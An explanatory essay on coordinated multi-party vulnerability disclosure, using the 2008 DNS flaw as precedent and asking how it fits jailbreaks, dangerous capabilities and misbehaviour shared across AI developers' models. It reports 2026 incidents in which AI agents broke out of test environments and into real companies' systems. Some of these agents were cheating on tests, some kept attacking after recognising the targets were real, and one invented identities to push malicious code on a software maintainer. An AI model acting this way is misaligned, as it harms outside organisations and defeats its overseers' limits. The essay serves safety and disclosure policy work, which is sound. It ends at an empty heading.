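# Coordinating the disclosure of a dangerous capability found in many developers' AI models

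## How one flaw in many vendors' products is disclosed

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw in a product before telling the public, under an agreed timetable. Software companies and security researchers settled on it after long disputes. They have since extended it, under the name multi-party disclosure, to the harder case in which one flaw affects many companies' products at once. AI developers now face a similar problem. A finding about one company's model sometimes applies to its rivals' models too, either because they can all give the same dangerous help or because one technique gets past all of their safety measures. AI has no settled procedure for handling such a finding, and the main proposals borrow from software.

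### The parties and the embargo

A case begins when a person or organisation, called the finder, discovers the flaw. The vendor, the company or project that makes the product, checks the report and prepares a correction, or patch. Deployers, the people and organisations that run the product, then have to install the patch, which can take weeks. The public normally learns of the flaw from an advisory once a patch exists. Another body, the coordinator, may receive the report, tell the other parties and manage the timetable. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which has done this work since 1988, describes these roles in *Understanding CVD*. It says the process aims to reduce harm by helping defenders to act while giving attackers as little advantage as possible.

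Many cases need no coordinator because the researcher can write to the company directly. CERT/CC recommends one when the researcher is inexperienced or short of time, when the researcher and vendor disagree (for example, about whether the flaw is real or when to publish), or when many vendors have to make changes. In that last case, the researcher may not know who all the vendors are.

Until the patches are ready, secrecy depends on an embargo, an agreed period during which those who know of the flaw publish nothing about it. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement among equals, with no contract or legal penalty behind it. Any participant may leave at any time, and the main sanction is that the others may exclude that participant from later cases. Because an embargo becomes more likely to fail with every person added and every week that passes, CERT/CC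 advises setting a fixed end date, keeping the embargo to between a few days and a few months, and telling as few people as possible. When a flaw affects many products, keeping the group small conflicts with the aim of getting them all patched, because a vendor that hasn't been told about the flaw cannot protect its customers.

### Why CERT/CC exists

CERT/CC was created in response to an emergency in which nobody knew whom to call. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected, according to *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's account. Morris soon regretted it and asked a friend to send an anonymous apology with instructions for removing the program. But the program had damaged the network so badly that few people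 received the message in time.

The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* records that an informal network of users dealt with the worm. Two researchers, Scherlis and Stephen Squires, did some of the coordination, spending 72 hours answering queries and linking the efforts at Berkeley and MIT. Scherlis then proposed a standing team to the head of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. On 14 November, twelve days after the attack, DARPA's deputy director for research agreed on the team with the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

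In a press release that December, DARPA (1988) argued that networks and computers were too varied for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. That reasoning still holds up. The new centre would keep a list of experts, site managers, companies and officials, and have the means to reach them quickly. DARPA also wanted it to be a focal point for finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploited them, and that task grew into the coordination of disclosure.

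### The flaw in the name system, 2008

Twenty years later CERT/CC helped handle a flaw that affected almost everything connected to the internet. The domain name system (DNS) turns names, such as a bank website's, into the numerical addresses of machines. Servers that look up addresses store the answers for a while, and an attacker who plants a false answer in the store can send everyone who relies on that server to the wrong machine. Engineers had known about this attack, called cache poisoning, since at least 1989 and had made it hard to carry out. A forged answer had to contain the right number out of about 65,000, and storing answers limited how often an attacker could guess.

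In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher at IOActive, was looking for a faster way to deliver video when he found a method that removed the limit on guesses. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that his test attacks succeeded in as little as ten seconds. The flaw was in the design of the protocol, the rules that all DNS software follows, so fixing one company's code would have left the others exposed.

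Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, president of the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium, which maintained the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March 2008, sixteen experts and vendors' engineers met in secret at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. Some had boarded a plane without knowing why. Vixie later wrote in *The list of 16?* (2008) that he had picked makers and operators of DNS servers who needed the most time to protect their customers, plus a few specialists who could help devise a fix. Another 50 people had useful expertise, but he thought inviting them would have "almost guaranteed a leak".

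The group settled on a stopgap that made an attacker guess a second random number as well as the first, which raised the number of attempts needed from tens of thousands to billions. The stopgap also did not directly reveal the flaw. The companies agreed to release their patches on the same day. Attackers routinely take patches apart to learn what they fix, so the first company to publish would have put every other company's customers in danger.

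To bring in more vendors, CERT/CC first sent a survey that gave no details of the flaw and asked which of them had written their own DNS software. It then sent a technical message and the timetable. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT's own study of the case, reports that roughly 150 vendors were contacted. The public record, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (CERT/CC, 2008), lists only 91, of which 37 had affected products, 10 did not, and 44 are marked "unknown". Most of the 91 were told on 21 April or 5 May, nine to eleven weeks before the release, but five were told only after the flaw was public. Two companies, Force10 and NEC, at first believed their products were safe and later corrected themselves.

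The patches came out on 8 July 2008, but OpenBSD, which had known about the flaw since 5 May, did not publish patches for its released versions until 23 July. Kaminsky announced the flaw at a press conference without explaining it and asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days. He planned to give the details on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

That request proved to be the weak point. Administrators had to decide whether to install a patch that could disrupt their networks and did not work properly with some firewalls, but they could not judge the danger for themselves. Some researchers, including Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security, suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky won over Ptacek and another sceptic by telling them what the flaw was. Matasano wrote a blog post to publish once the details were public. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar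 Flake, who thought silence more harmful than open discussion, published a nearly correct guess at the flaw. Matasano then published its post by mistake, which confirmed his guess. The company withdrew the post, but copies had already spread. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* includes Kaminsky's advice to administrators ("Patch. Today. Now. Yes, stay late.") and Ptacek's apology.

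Working attack code appeared on 23 July, and by 30 July there were confirmed attacks. Kaminsky spoke on 6 August, sixteen days after the details of the flaw became public. *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008) describes the hall as full to the floor.

Faber judged that the procedure had worked, that the fourteen weeks of private preparation had added very little risk, and that the planned month between patch and explanation would have been long enough. Among the home users whose traffic Faber measured, 70 per cent were exposed when the measurements began and 47 per cent after the first weekend. Patching had mostly ended within a month, with 20 to 25 per cent still vulnerable. The leak caused harm by letting attacks begin before that month was up.

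CERT is assessing its own work here, but the dates support its account. A large and changing group of competitors kept a serious secret from the end of March to July, and the eventual leak did not come from them. The second half of the plan looks weaker. In *Black Ops 2008*, a talk later that year, Kaminsky conceded that the first person to work out the flaw needed about two days. After 8 July, then, secrecy depended on the restraint of people who had signed nothing, and the patch did little to hide the flaw. The effort also depended heavily on Kaminsky's personal contacts. MIT Technology Review asked what would have happened if he had lacked connections in the industry, and pointed out that no person or organisation was in charge of repairing the internet.

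### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same model may draft a contract, fix a program and explain a point of virology, and some of its abilities are hazardous. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

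O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, prefer the term "dual-use" because the skill of finding software vulnerabilities helps people fix them as well as exploit them. They take their definition from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that such definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts as dangerous may send a coordinator too many reports or none.

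Developers try to keep users away from these capabilities with safeguards. For example, they train a model to refuse certain requests or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. They add that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it.

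A jailbreak is thus fairly close to a software flaw, with a vendor who can issue something like a patch. A dangerous capability fits this pattern less well. Blocking one jailbreak leaves the capability in the model, where the next jailbreak can reach it. Some of the people and firms best placed to reduce the harm may also be outside the AI industry, such as the maintainer of a vulnerable program or a firm that sells synthetic DNA and can screen its orders. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose sending reports from the finder through a coordinator to "defenders", a group that includes developers, government agencies and other private firms.

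Rival models often share abilities because their developers train them in similar ways. Their training data overlaps heavily, since much of the text and code comes from the public web. Developers also build on the same family of neural networks and follow similar steps, first teaching a model to predict text and then refining its behaviour with feedback. The leading companies use computing power on a comparable scale. Most abilities emerge from this general training rather than being added one by one, so a skill that appears in one company's model has a fair chance of appearing in a competitor's before long. The resemblance has limits, as the two models out of four show. The name system also had exceptions, since the makers of PowerDNS and MaraDNS had adopted the extra random number years earlier and had nothing to repair.

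Disclosing a dangerous capability shared by many AI models differs from the 2008 case in two important ways. Kaminsky's flaw came from a written protocol, so engineers could meet and agree on a change to how their products followed it. No comparable protocol explains the similarities between AI models. The list of affected products may also keep growing because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, weaker models may later acquire capabilities that only the most advanced models have today.

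*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes disclosure as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. CERT/CC, which published the guide, could not answer that question when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method had no products to repair, and nobody had a list of the companies that used it. The companies that make frontier models are few and easy to name, but a finder who learns that five companies' models can all do something dangerous must still decide whom to tell, in what order, and through whom.

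## When a finding applies to a whole class of models

A class-wide finding applies to several developers' models. The person who discovers it first has to work out what the models have in common. A shared bypass is one technique that defeats several developers' safeguards. A shared capability is something dangerous that several models can do when their safeguards are absent or fail. A shared tendency is misbehaviour that several developers' models show without any user asking for it. These can occur together, as when one jailbreak draws the same hazardous virology advice from four models.

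### Whom each kind affects

Jailbreaks that work on one developer's models have also worked on others'. A shared jailbreak therefore concerns every developer whose safeguards it bypasses. Each can test it on its own model, fix the safeguard and search its records for earlier use. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists responses that range from patching the one jailbreak to checking users' identities and, at the extreme, closing public access. These measures work for models that stay on the developer's own computers. But the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers have very little control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

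A warning about a shared bypass needs evidence that the same technique works on each model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. CNAS reports that AISI also developed a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours. A skilled team could evidently defeat both companies' safeguards, but these results don't show that the same technique works on both.

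With a shared capability, the people most at risk are outside the AI industry, and the developer has nothing to patch. It can strengthen its safeguards, delay a release, restrict the model to vetted users or give defenders early access. O'Brien and colleagues add that companies that rent out computing power can tighten security, keep records and enforce restrictions. Their proposal is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. That time may be short. According to the Center for AI Safety, AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The gap in biology may be different. Once an open-weight model has the capability, nobody can withdraw that model.

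A shared tendency can cause harm without a malicious user, so safeguards that screen users' requests may not help. Anyone whose systems the model can reach is at risk, including the people testing it. O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote mainly about capabilities, suggested that a model's propensity to cause extreme harm might also be worth reporting. Two years later, several developers' models showed such a propensity.

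### The escapes from test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. It had reduced their safeguards and cut them off from the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

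The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged a similar case in early August. Google confirmed three more cases on 18 September, although they dated from May.

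Four leading developers' models seemed to share a dangerous behavior, but much of the resemblance came from how the models were tested. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had given a fictional target a real domain name and had unintentionally left internet access open. Anthropic had told its models that they had no such access. The real site had weak security, and Irregular argues that most frontier models could have broken into it, so the incident revealed little about any one of them. OpenAI's case was different because its agents had to break out.

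The models also differed in what they did after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs that reached the site with the unlucky name, and carried on each time. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it reached the same conclusion in another test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also stopped.

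The companies also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment, meaning a failure of the model to pursue what its developer intends. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for pursuing a narrow task recklessly. A coordinator who asked developers to look for "misalignment" could have received a report from Anthropic but not from Google.

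Meanwhile, AISI had run a fairer comparison by accident while testing seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

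The tendency looks largely specific to one model on those figures, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

There is better evidence for a narrower shared tendency for agents to go out of bounds when their assigned task seems impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had failed to reach its intended target before it turned to a real one. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although others broke the rules even when they had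 what they needed.

To test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI also named cheating for reward as a main driver of its incident. Both companies were investigating themselves, but they identified a cause that other developers could look for in their own training.

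Other developers can also copy the precautions. Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must now block internet access by default, check that each task has a solution, state the limits as instructions and monitor every run as it happens.

### Establishing the claim

Irregular's mistake shows how one faulty test can make several companies' models look alike. Before claiming that a result holds for a class of models, a finder should therefore repeat the test on named versions of each model, record which safeguards were on, and preferably have someone else confirm the result with a separately built test.

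The right test conditions depend on the claim. A shared bypass has to be tested on the products as the public uses them, with their safeguards on. The finder needs the safeguards off to establish a shared capability, because a model may refuse to do something it can do. Developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, but few outside researchers have that access. A researcher without it may mistake differences in the companies' safeguards for differences in what their models can do.

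Detecting a tendency may take a very large number of runs. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a model misbehaves in exactly one in 10,000 runs, and the runs are independent, a tester who carries out 1,000 runs has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 runs, so a small test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

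The finder also has to give each model the same number of attempts, the same tools and computing budget, and the same amount of expert time spent adapting the questions to it. Someone who has worked on one company's model for three months and a rival's for an afternoon will probably find more in the first. O'Brien and colleagues note that extra software tools and refinements after training can draw out abilities that a model otherwise seems to lack.

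AISI's runs show how uneven testing effort makes models harder to compare. The five models with no incidents averaged about nine runs each. A model as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 would still have no incidents in nine independent runs about one time in eight.

Testers can also compare the model with weaker models and ordinary tools. Irregular usually runs an older model alongside the one it is assessing. If the older model or a web search gives the same help, the finding is not specific to frontier models. The comparison also helps show which models the finding applies to. If freely downloadable models already have the ability, privately warning five leading companies will achieve little.

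The finder will not be able to test some models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had done most of the damage in July, and restricted its own researchers' access to it. An outsider can only judge such a model by its size, its training or its results on related tests. The report should give that judgement and the reasons for it separately from the measured results, and ask the developer to run the test.

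### A hypothetical biology finding

Suppose a biosecurity laboratory suspects that frontier models can guide a novice through a hazardous step in work with a pathogen. It writes 40 questions to put to six developers' models and arranges for experts to mark the answers. The figures here are invented.

The developers of models A, B and C agree to switch off their safeguards for the test. The models answer 31, 29 and 33 questions correctly. An older public model answers 12 correctly, and novices with a web search answer 9. The laboratory has only the public versions of D and E, which refuse most of the questions. D answers 9 and gets 7 right, and E answers 8 and gets 5 right. Both do about as well as A on published tests of harmless laboratory skills. Model F is unreleased, and nobody outside its developer can use it.

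The laboratory can report the capability as confirmed in A, B and C. It has grounds to suspect the capability in D and E but no comparable scores, because the questions that got past the safeguards were probably the milder ones. It has no direct evidence about F, and "untested, but trained on a similar scale to A" would be a more honest description than a probability based on the three positive results. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 80 per cent. But that estimate is valid only if the models are interchangeable, and the laboratory tested the ones whose developers were willing to cooperate.

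The developers of A, B and C can start to strengthen their safeguards at once. The developers of D and E can find out whether their models have the capability by running the 40 questions with safeguards off, and F's developer can do the same before release. If D then scores 30 and E scores 13, close to the older public model's score, the finding covers four models. An announcement that "all leading models" had the capability would have been wrong about E and a guess about F.

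If C is an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so people could still get the help from C even if A, B and D had better safeguards. The laboratory would then have more reason to warn sellers of synthetic DNA, whose screening does not depend on which model a customer used.

### Two severity scales

Two proposals from 2026 offer ways to grade such reports, although both are for jailbreaks rather than capabilities. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale when it restored Fable 5, which had been suspended following a US government order. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

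An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and output that would significantly speed up an expert gets the top score. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so a published jailbreak gets the full score and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential may get zero.

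The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example when a jailbreak has no quick remedy or becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

CNAS proposes four axes for the US government to rate jailbreaks, covering biology and other fields as well as cyberattacks. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many in a single field, or many across several fields. Depth is whether it lasts for one reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting capabilities are, from minor or already available ones to those that enable severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS wants the government's response to grow with the risk, but it sets no points or formula.

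Neither scale has an axis for the number of developers affected. Breadth and universality concern what a technique can do, so a jailbreak that works on six companies' models can get the same score as one that works on a single company's. CNAS wants testers to try each reported jailbreak on models across the industry, but none of its four axes obviously covers the result.

### When a common capability scores low

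Both scales also score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, so a jailbreak scores lower the more models offer the same capability.

Suppose a certain attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time without AI and 20 per cent of the time with help from any one of three equally capable models, whose safeguards have all failed. If one developer repairs its safeguards, attackers can switch to the other two models and still succeed 20 per cent of the time. Each jailbreak therefore gets a 0 on Anthropic's scale, because it adds nothing to what attackers can do with the other models. Yet if all three developers repaired their safeguards, the success rate would fall back to 5 per cent, preventing three-quarters of the successful attacks.

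Anthropic's comparison includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", so much depends on what counts as available. A rival's model that refuses to help hardly counts, but the same model with a well-known jailbreak probably does. If one jailbreak works on every developer's model, each developer could cite the others' broken safeguards as a reason to treat its own as unimportant.

The comparison still makes sense for the decision Anthropic had in mind. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company that withdraws its model deprives its customers of a product and gains little safety. Anthropic also argues that a widespread skill benefits defenders, so if many models can already find a certain software flaw, Fable should be free to find and fix it too. That argument is fairly strong for software but weaker for biology. As the Center for AI Safety points out, even a vaccine developed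 with AI's help would take a long time to arrive, and many people would die in the meantime.

Anthropic's own example covers only the case where the score falls after defenders have caught up. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have scored high. The same jailbreak scores 0 today because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The score also falls when a dangerous capability spreads to six companies' models, but then only the attackers have gained.

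CNAS's axes have the same weakness, because the lowest level of the "unlocks" axis groups "already available" with "low severity". The weakness does less harm here because a low rating on one axis doesn't end the assessment. CNAS also allows for responses outside the models, such as government help to secure the systems that attackers are likely to target.

A coordinator could avoid most of the problem by grading a class-wide finding twice. The first grade would compare each model with everything else available, which helps its developer decide how drastically to act alone. The second would compare the whole group with the tools that would remain if every affected developer acted. In the biology example, the second grade would compare scores of around 30 out of 40 with the older model's 12, a large gain that model-by-model grading would miss. If C's parameters are already public, C belongs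 among the tools that remain, so the developers' joint action would achieve much less, although the danger to the public is just as great.

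## The multi-vendor procedure and where it stops fitting

A finder who has shown that a finding holds for several developers' models still has to report it to those developers. Software security has detailed guides for doing this. The two main ones are CERT/CC's, a website that is revised from time to time, and FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, produced its guide with a US government agency because the existing international standards dealt mainly with one researcher reporting to one company.

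### From report to publication

A finder opens a case at CERT/CC by submitting a web form, and thereby accepts that CERT/CC will manage the timetable and decide what to publish on its own site. CERT/CC adds that the finder still owns the information and may release it at any time, so the procedure works only with finders who choose to wait. Most finders in software do. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4 per cent went straight to full publication. Machine-learning researchers started from a different custom. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) reports that those who studied attacks on algorithms tended to publish without warning the people who built or used those algorithms.

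A finder who wants to warn several AI developers has to do most of the work alone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. When one technique works against many companies' models, the finder has to report it to each company separately.

CERT/CC next checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or implied security policy. A jailbreak fits that definition, since it gets past a rule the developer set. So does an agent's habit of breaking into outside companies during tests. A dangerous capability fits badly, because a model that explains virology well may be doing what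 its developer intended.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a wider category, the "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. But a developer could still argue that its model's knowledge of virology is not a flaw because it expected the model to have it. A coordinator for AI would have to accept reports based on the danger they describe, whether or not the product has malfunctioned.

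The next step is to find everyone affected. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two patterns. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. Its maker writes one fix, and the other vendors build that fix into their products. In a horizontal supply chain, several vendors have the same flaw in products they wrote separately, and each has to write its own fix.

A class-wide AI finding is closest to the horizontal pattern, which is rarer and harder to coordinate. The flaws made public in 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remain among the most complex cases CERT/CC has handled. In another case, its analysts found more than 23,000 Android apps that did not secure their connections properly, and dealt with thousands of vendors. Spot checks suggested that many of the programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Each AI developer may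 also have a vertical chain below it, because other businesses build products on its models.

CERT/CC used to hold a separate conversation with each vendor. This kept information contained but made CERT/CC a bottleneck. Having every participant write separately to every other is worse, because *N* participants form (*N*² − *N*)/2 pairs. Eight developers and a coordinator would form 36. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* describes the current system, a web platform called VINCE that gives each case a private message board. CERT/CC invites the finder and the vendors, who can then talk to one another directly. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, a vendor that does not open an account cannot see the report or take part.

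CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the report describes a real vulnerability, whether a recent or upcoming release already deals with it, when a fix might be ready and what else the vendor needs to know. Rival AI developers could answer the same questions. They might also value being able to report anonymously, since CERT/CC lets a vendor that finds a flaw in its own and other companies' products report it without the others learning its name.

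The embargo normally lasts 45 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC then publishes whether or not a fix exists, although the date is negotiable. It allows longer when the remedy requires a change to a standard or to a core part of an operating system, and less when attacks have begun. Before publication, CERT/CC shares the details with people it trusts who can contribute to a solution. These often include vendors whose products turn out to be safe, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. They can be told at different times, and CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives priority to the vendors who have to write a fix, since everyone else is waiting for them.

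One or two weeks before the publication date, CERT/CC sends a draft of its public note to the vendors and the finder for correction. A vendor that disagrees may add a statement, which CERT/CC prints word for word. CERT/CC, the vendors and the finder then publish their advisories on the same day, usually under a shared identifying number so that customers can tell they concern the same flaw. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, had two numbers for a while after more than one party found it independently.

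### What ends an embargo early

An embargo is over once the details appear in public or someone finds evidence of attacks. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises everyone involved to publish whatever guidance they have at that point, even if the vendor can say only that it is working on the problem. A second, independent report suggests that the flaw is easy to find, so the vendor should consider moving faster. Coordinators of AI findings would probably see many duplicate reports, because many people probe the same few public models.

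Vendors also work at different speeds, so the coordinator may have to choose between holding back a finished fix that one vendor's customers need and publishing while another vendor's customers still have none. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* offers no general answer. If a vendor refuses to wait for the rest, the coordinator can shorten the embargo for everyone, tell that vendor later than the others, or give it no notice before the public announcement, which CERT/CC considers nearly always the worst option.

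A slow vendor cannot hold up a case forever. CERT/CC treats a vendor as unresponsive after two weeks of silence if an agreed date has passed, or after six weeks if there was no agreed date. The finder may then publish, preferably sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

FIRST and CERT/CC give different advice about what to say in public before the fixes are out. FIRST considers a limited notice a useful compromise when many vendors are involved and secrecy is hard to keep. The notice can name the product, the worst possible effect and where the full advisory will appear, but not hint at how an attack would work. The maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, gave five days' warning of this kind in April 2016. In *Disclosure Timing*, CERT/CC advises against teasing a vulnerability before the fixes are out, because in its experience a skilled person who knows that a particular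 feature is flawed can find the flaw.

The 2008 leak supports CERT/CC, although five days give an attacker much less time than the month Kaminsky wanted. The same kind of notice would reveal more about an AI model, because someone who hears that a model can help with a certain attack can start by asking the model, without first having to find a flaw as they would in a program.

### Six events, 32 states and 70 histories

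*A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)* (Householder and Spring, 2022) sets out every order in which a case could unfold, in order to measure how well disclosure works. The model has six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place on users' systems, the public learns of the flaw, someone publishes an exploit (a working method of attack), and someone observes attacks.

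The vendor's three events have to happen in order, because a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about and nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist. A vendor is therefore at one of four stages: unaware, aware, ready with a fix, or finished deploying it. Each of the other three events has either happened or not, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations and a total of 4 × 8 = 32 states.

Six events could in principle occur in 720 orders, and one-sixth of these, 120, keep the vendor's steps in sequence. Two simplifying assumptions remove another 50. The vendor learns of the flaw as soon as the public does, and the public learns of it as soon as someone publishes an exploit. The 70 histories that remain fall into four groups:

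| How the news spreads | Ways to fit in the fix and its deployment | Points at which attacks can begin | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor learns first, then the public, and an exploit follows | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| The vendor learns first, then an exploit alerts the public | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| The public learns first, which alerts the vendor, and an exploit follows | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| An exploit appears first and alerts both | 1 | 4 | 4 |

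Householder and Spring use the list to estimate how often a good outcome would happen by luck, so they can judge how much skill coordinators add. For a fix to be ready before the public learns of the flaw, the vendor must first hear of the flaw before the public does and before anyone publishes an exploit. If every permitted event is equally likely to come next at each step, the chance of this is one in three. The vendor must then finish the fix before either of those events, which also has a one in three chance. Luck alone would therefore produce this outcome in one case out of nine, so a coordinator who regularly does much better is probably contributing something.

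With several vendors, the coordinator has to follow each one separately. CERT/CC gives the example of a flaw that affects three vendors, only one of which knows about it. What the public and the attackers know is the same for all vendors, so a case with *n* vendors has 4ⁿ × 8 states. One vendor gives 32 states, three give 512 and eight give 524,288. The 37 vendors with affected products in 2008 would give about 1.5 × 10²³.

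Those totals overstate the paperwork, since tracking eight vendors takes only eight table entries and three facts about the outside world. But nobody can write separate instructions for half a million situations, so each participant needs rules that depend on its own position and a few shared facts. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes such a protocol. Organisations could follow it from their own systems, without relying on a single platform such as VINCE, whose failure would leave CERT/CC unable to coordinate effectively.

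Vultron uses three separate records. The first tracks each participant's handling of the report, from receipt through checking to acceptance, postponement or closure. The second tracks whether the case is before, during or after the embargo, the three periods set out in Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023). The third tracks the case through the six events. Each record limits what the others can contain. For example, a vendor still checking a report knows of the flaw but cannot yet have a fix. The finder starts further along than the vendors because, as CERT/CC notes, people report a flaw only after deciding that it is real and worth the effort.

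The records of the report and the embargo would carry over to AI with little change, but the record of the case would not. A company that runs a model on its own servers can deploy a fix almost as soon as it is ready, but one that has released an open-weight model cannot install anything on other people's copies. CERT/CC gives vendors in that position one state fewer. If two of the eight developers have released open weights, the total number of possible case states therefore falls to 4⁶ × 3² × 8 = 294,912, even though the case is harder to handle. It is also unclear what "fix ready" would mean for a dangerous capability.

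### The analogy as an argument

The case for copying this procedure rests on an analogy. Multi-party disclosure reduces the harm from a shared software flaw when five conditions hold: the coordinator can list the affected vendors, each vendor can act on the notice, the notice helps vendors more than attackers, the vendors want to act, and secrecy has a natural end. If the same conditions hold for a class-wide AI finding, the procedure should work there too. They hold fairly well for a shared bypass of models that stay on their developers' servers. Most partly fail for a shared capability. Several hold for a shared tendency, but secrecy is less useful there anyway.

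### Listing the affected developers

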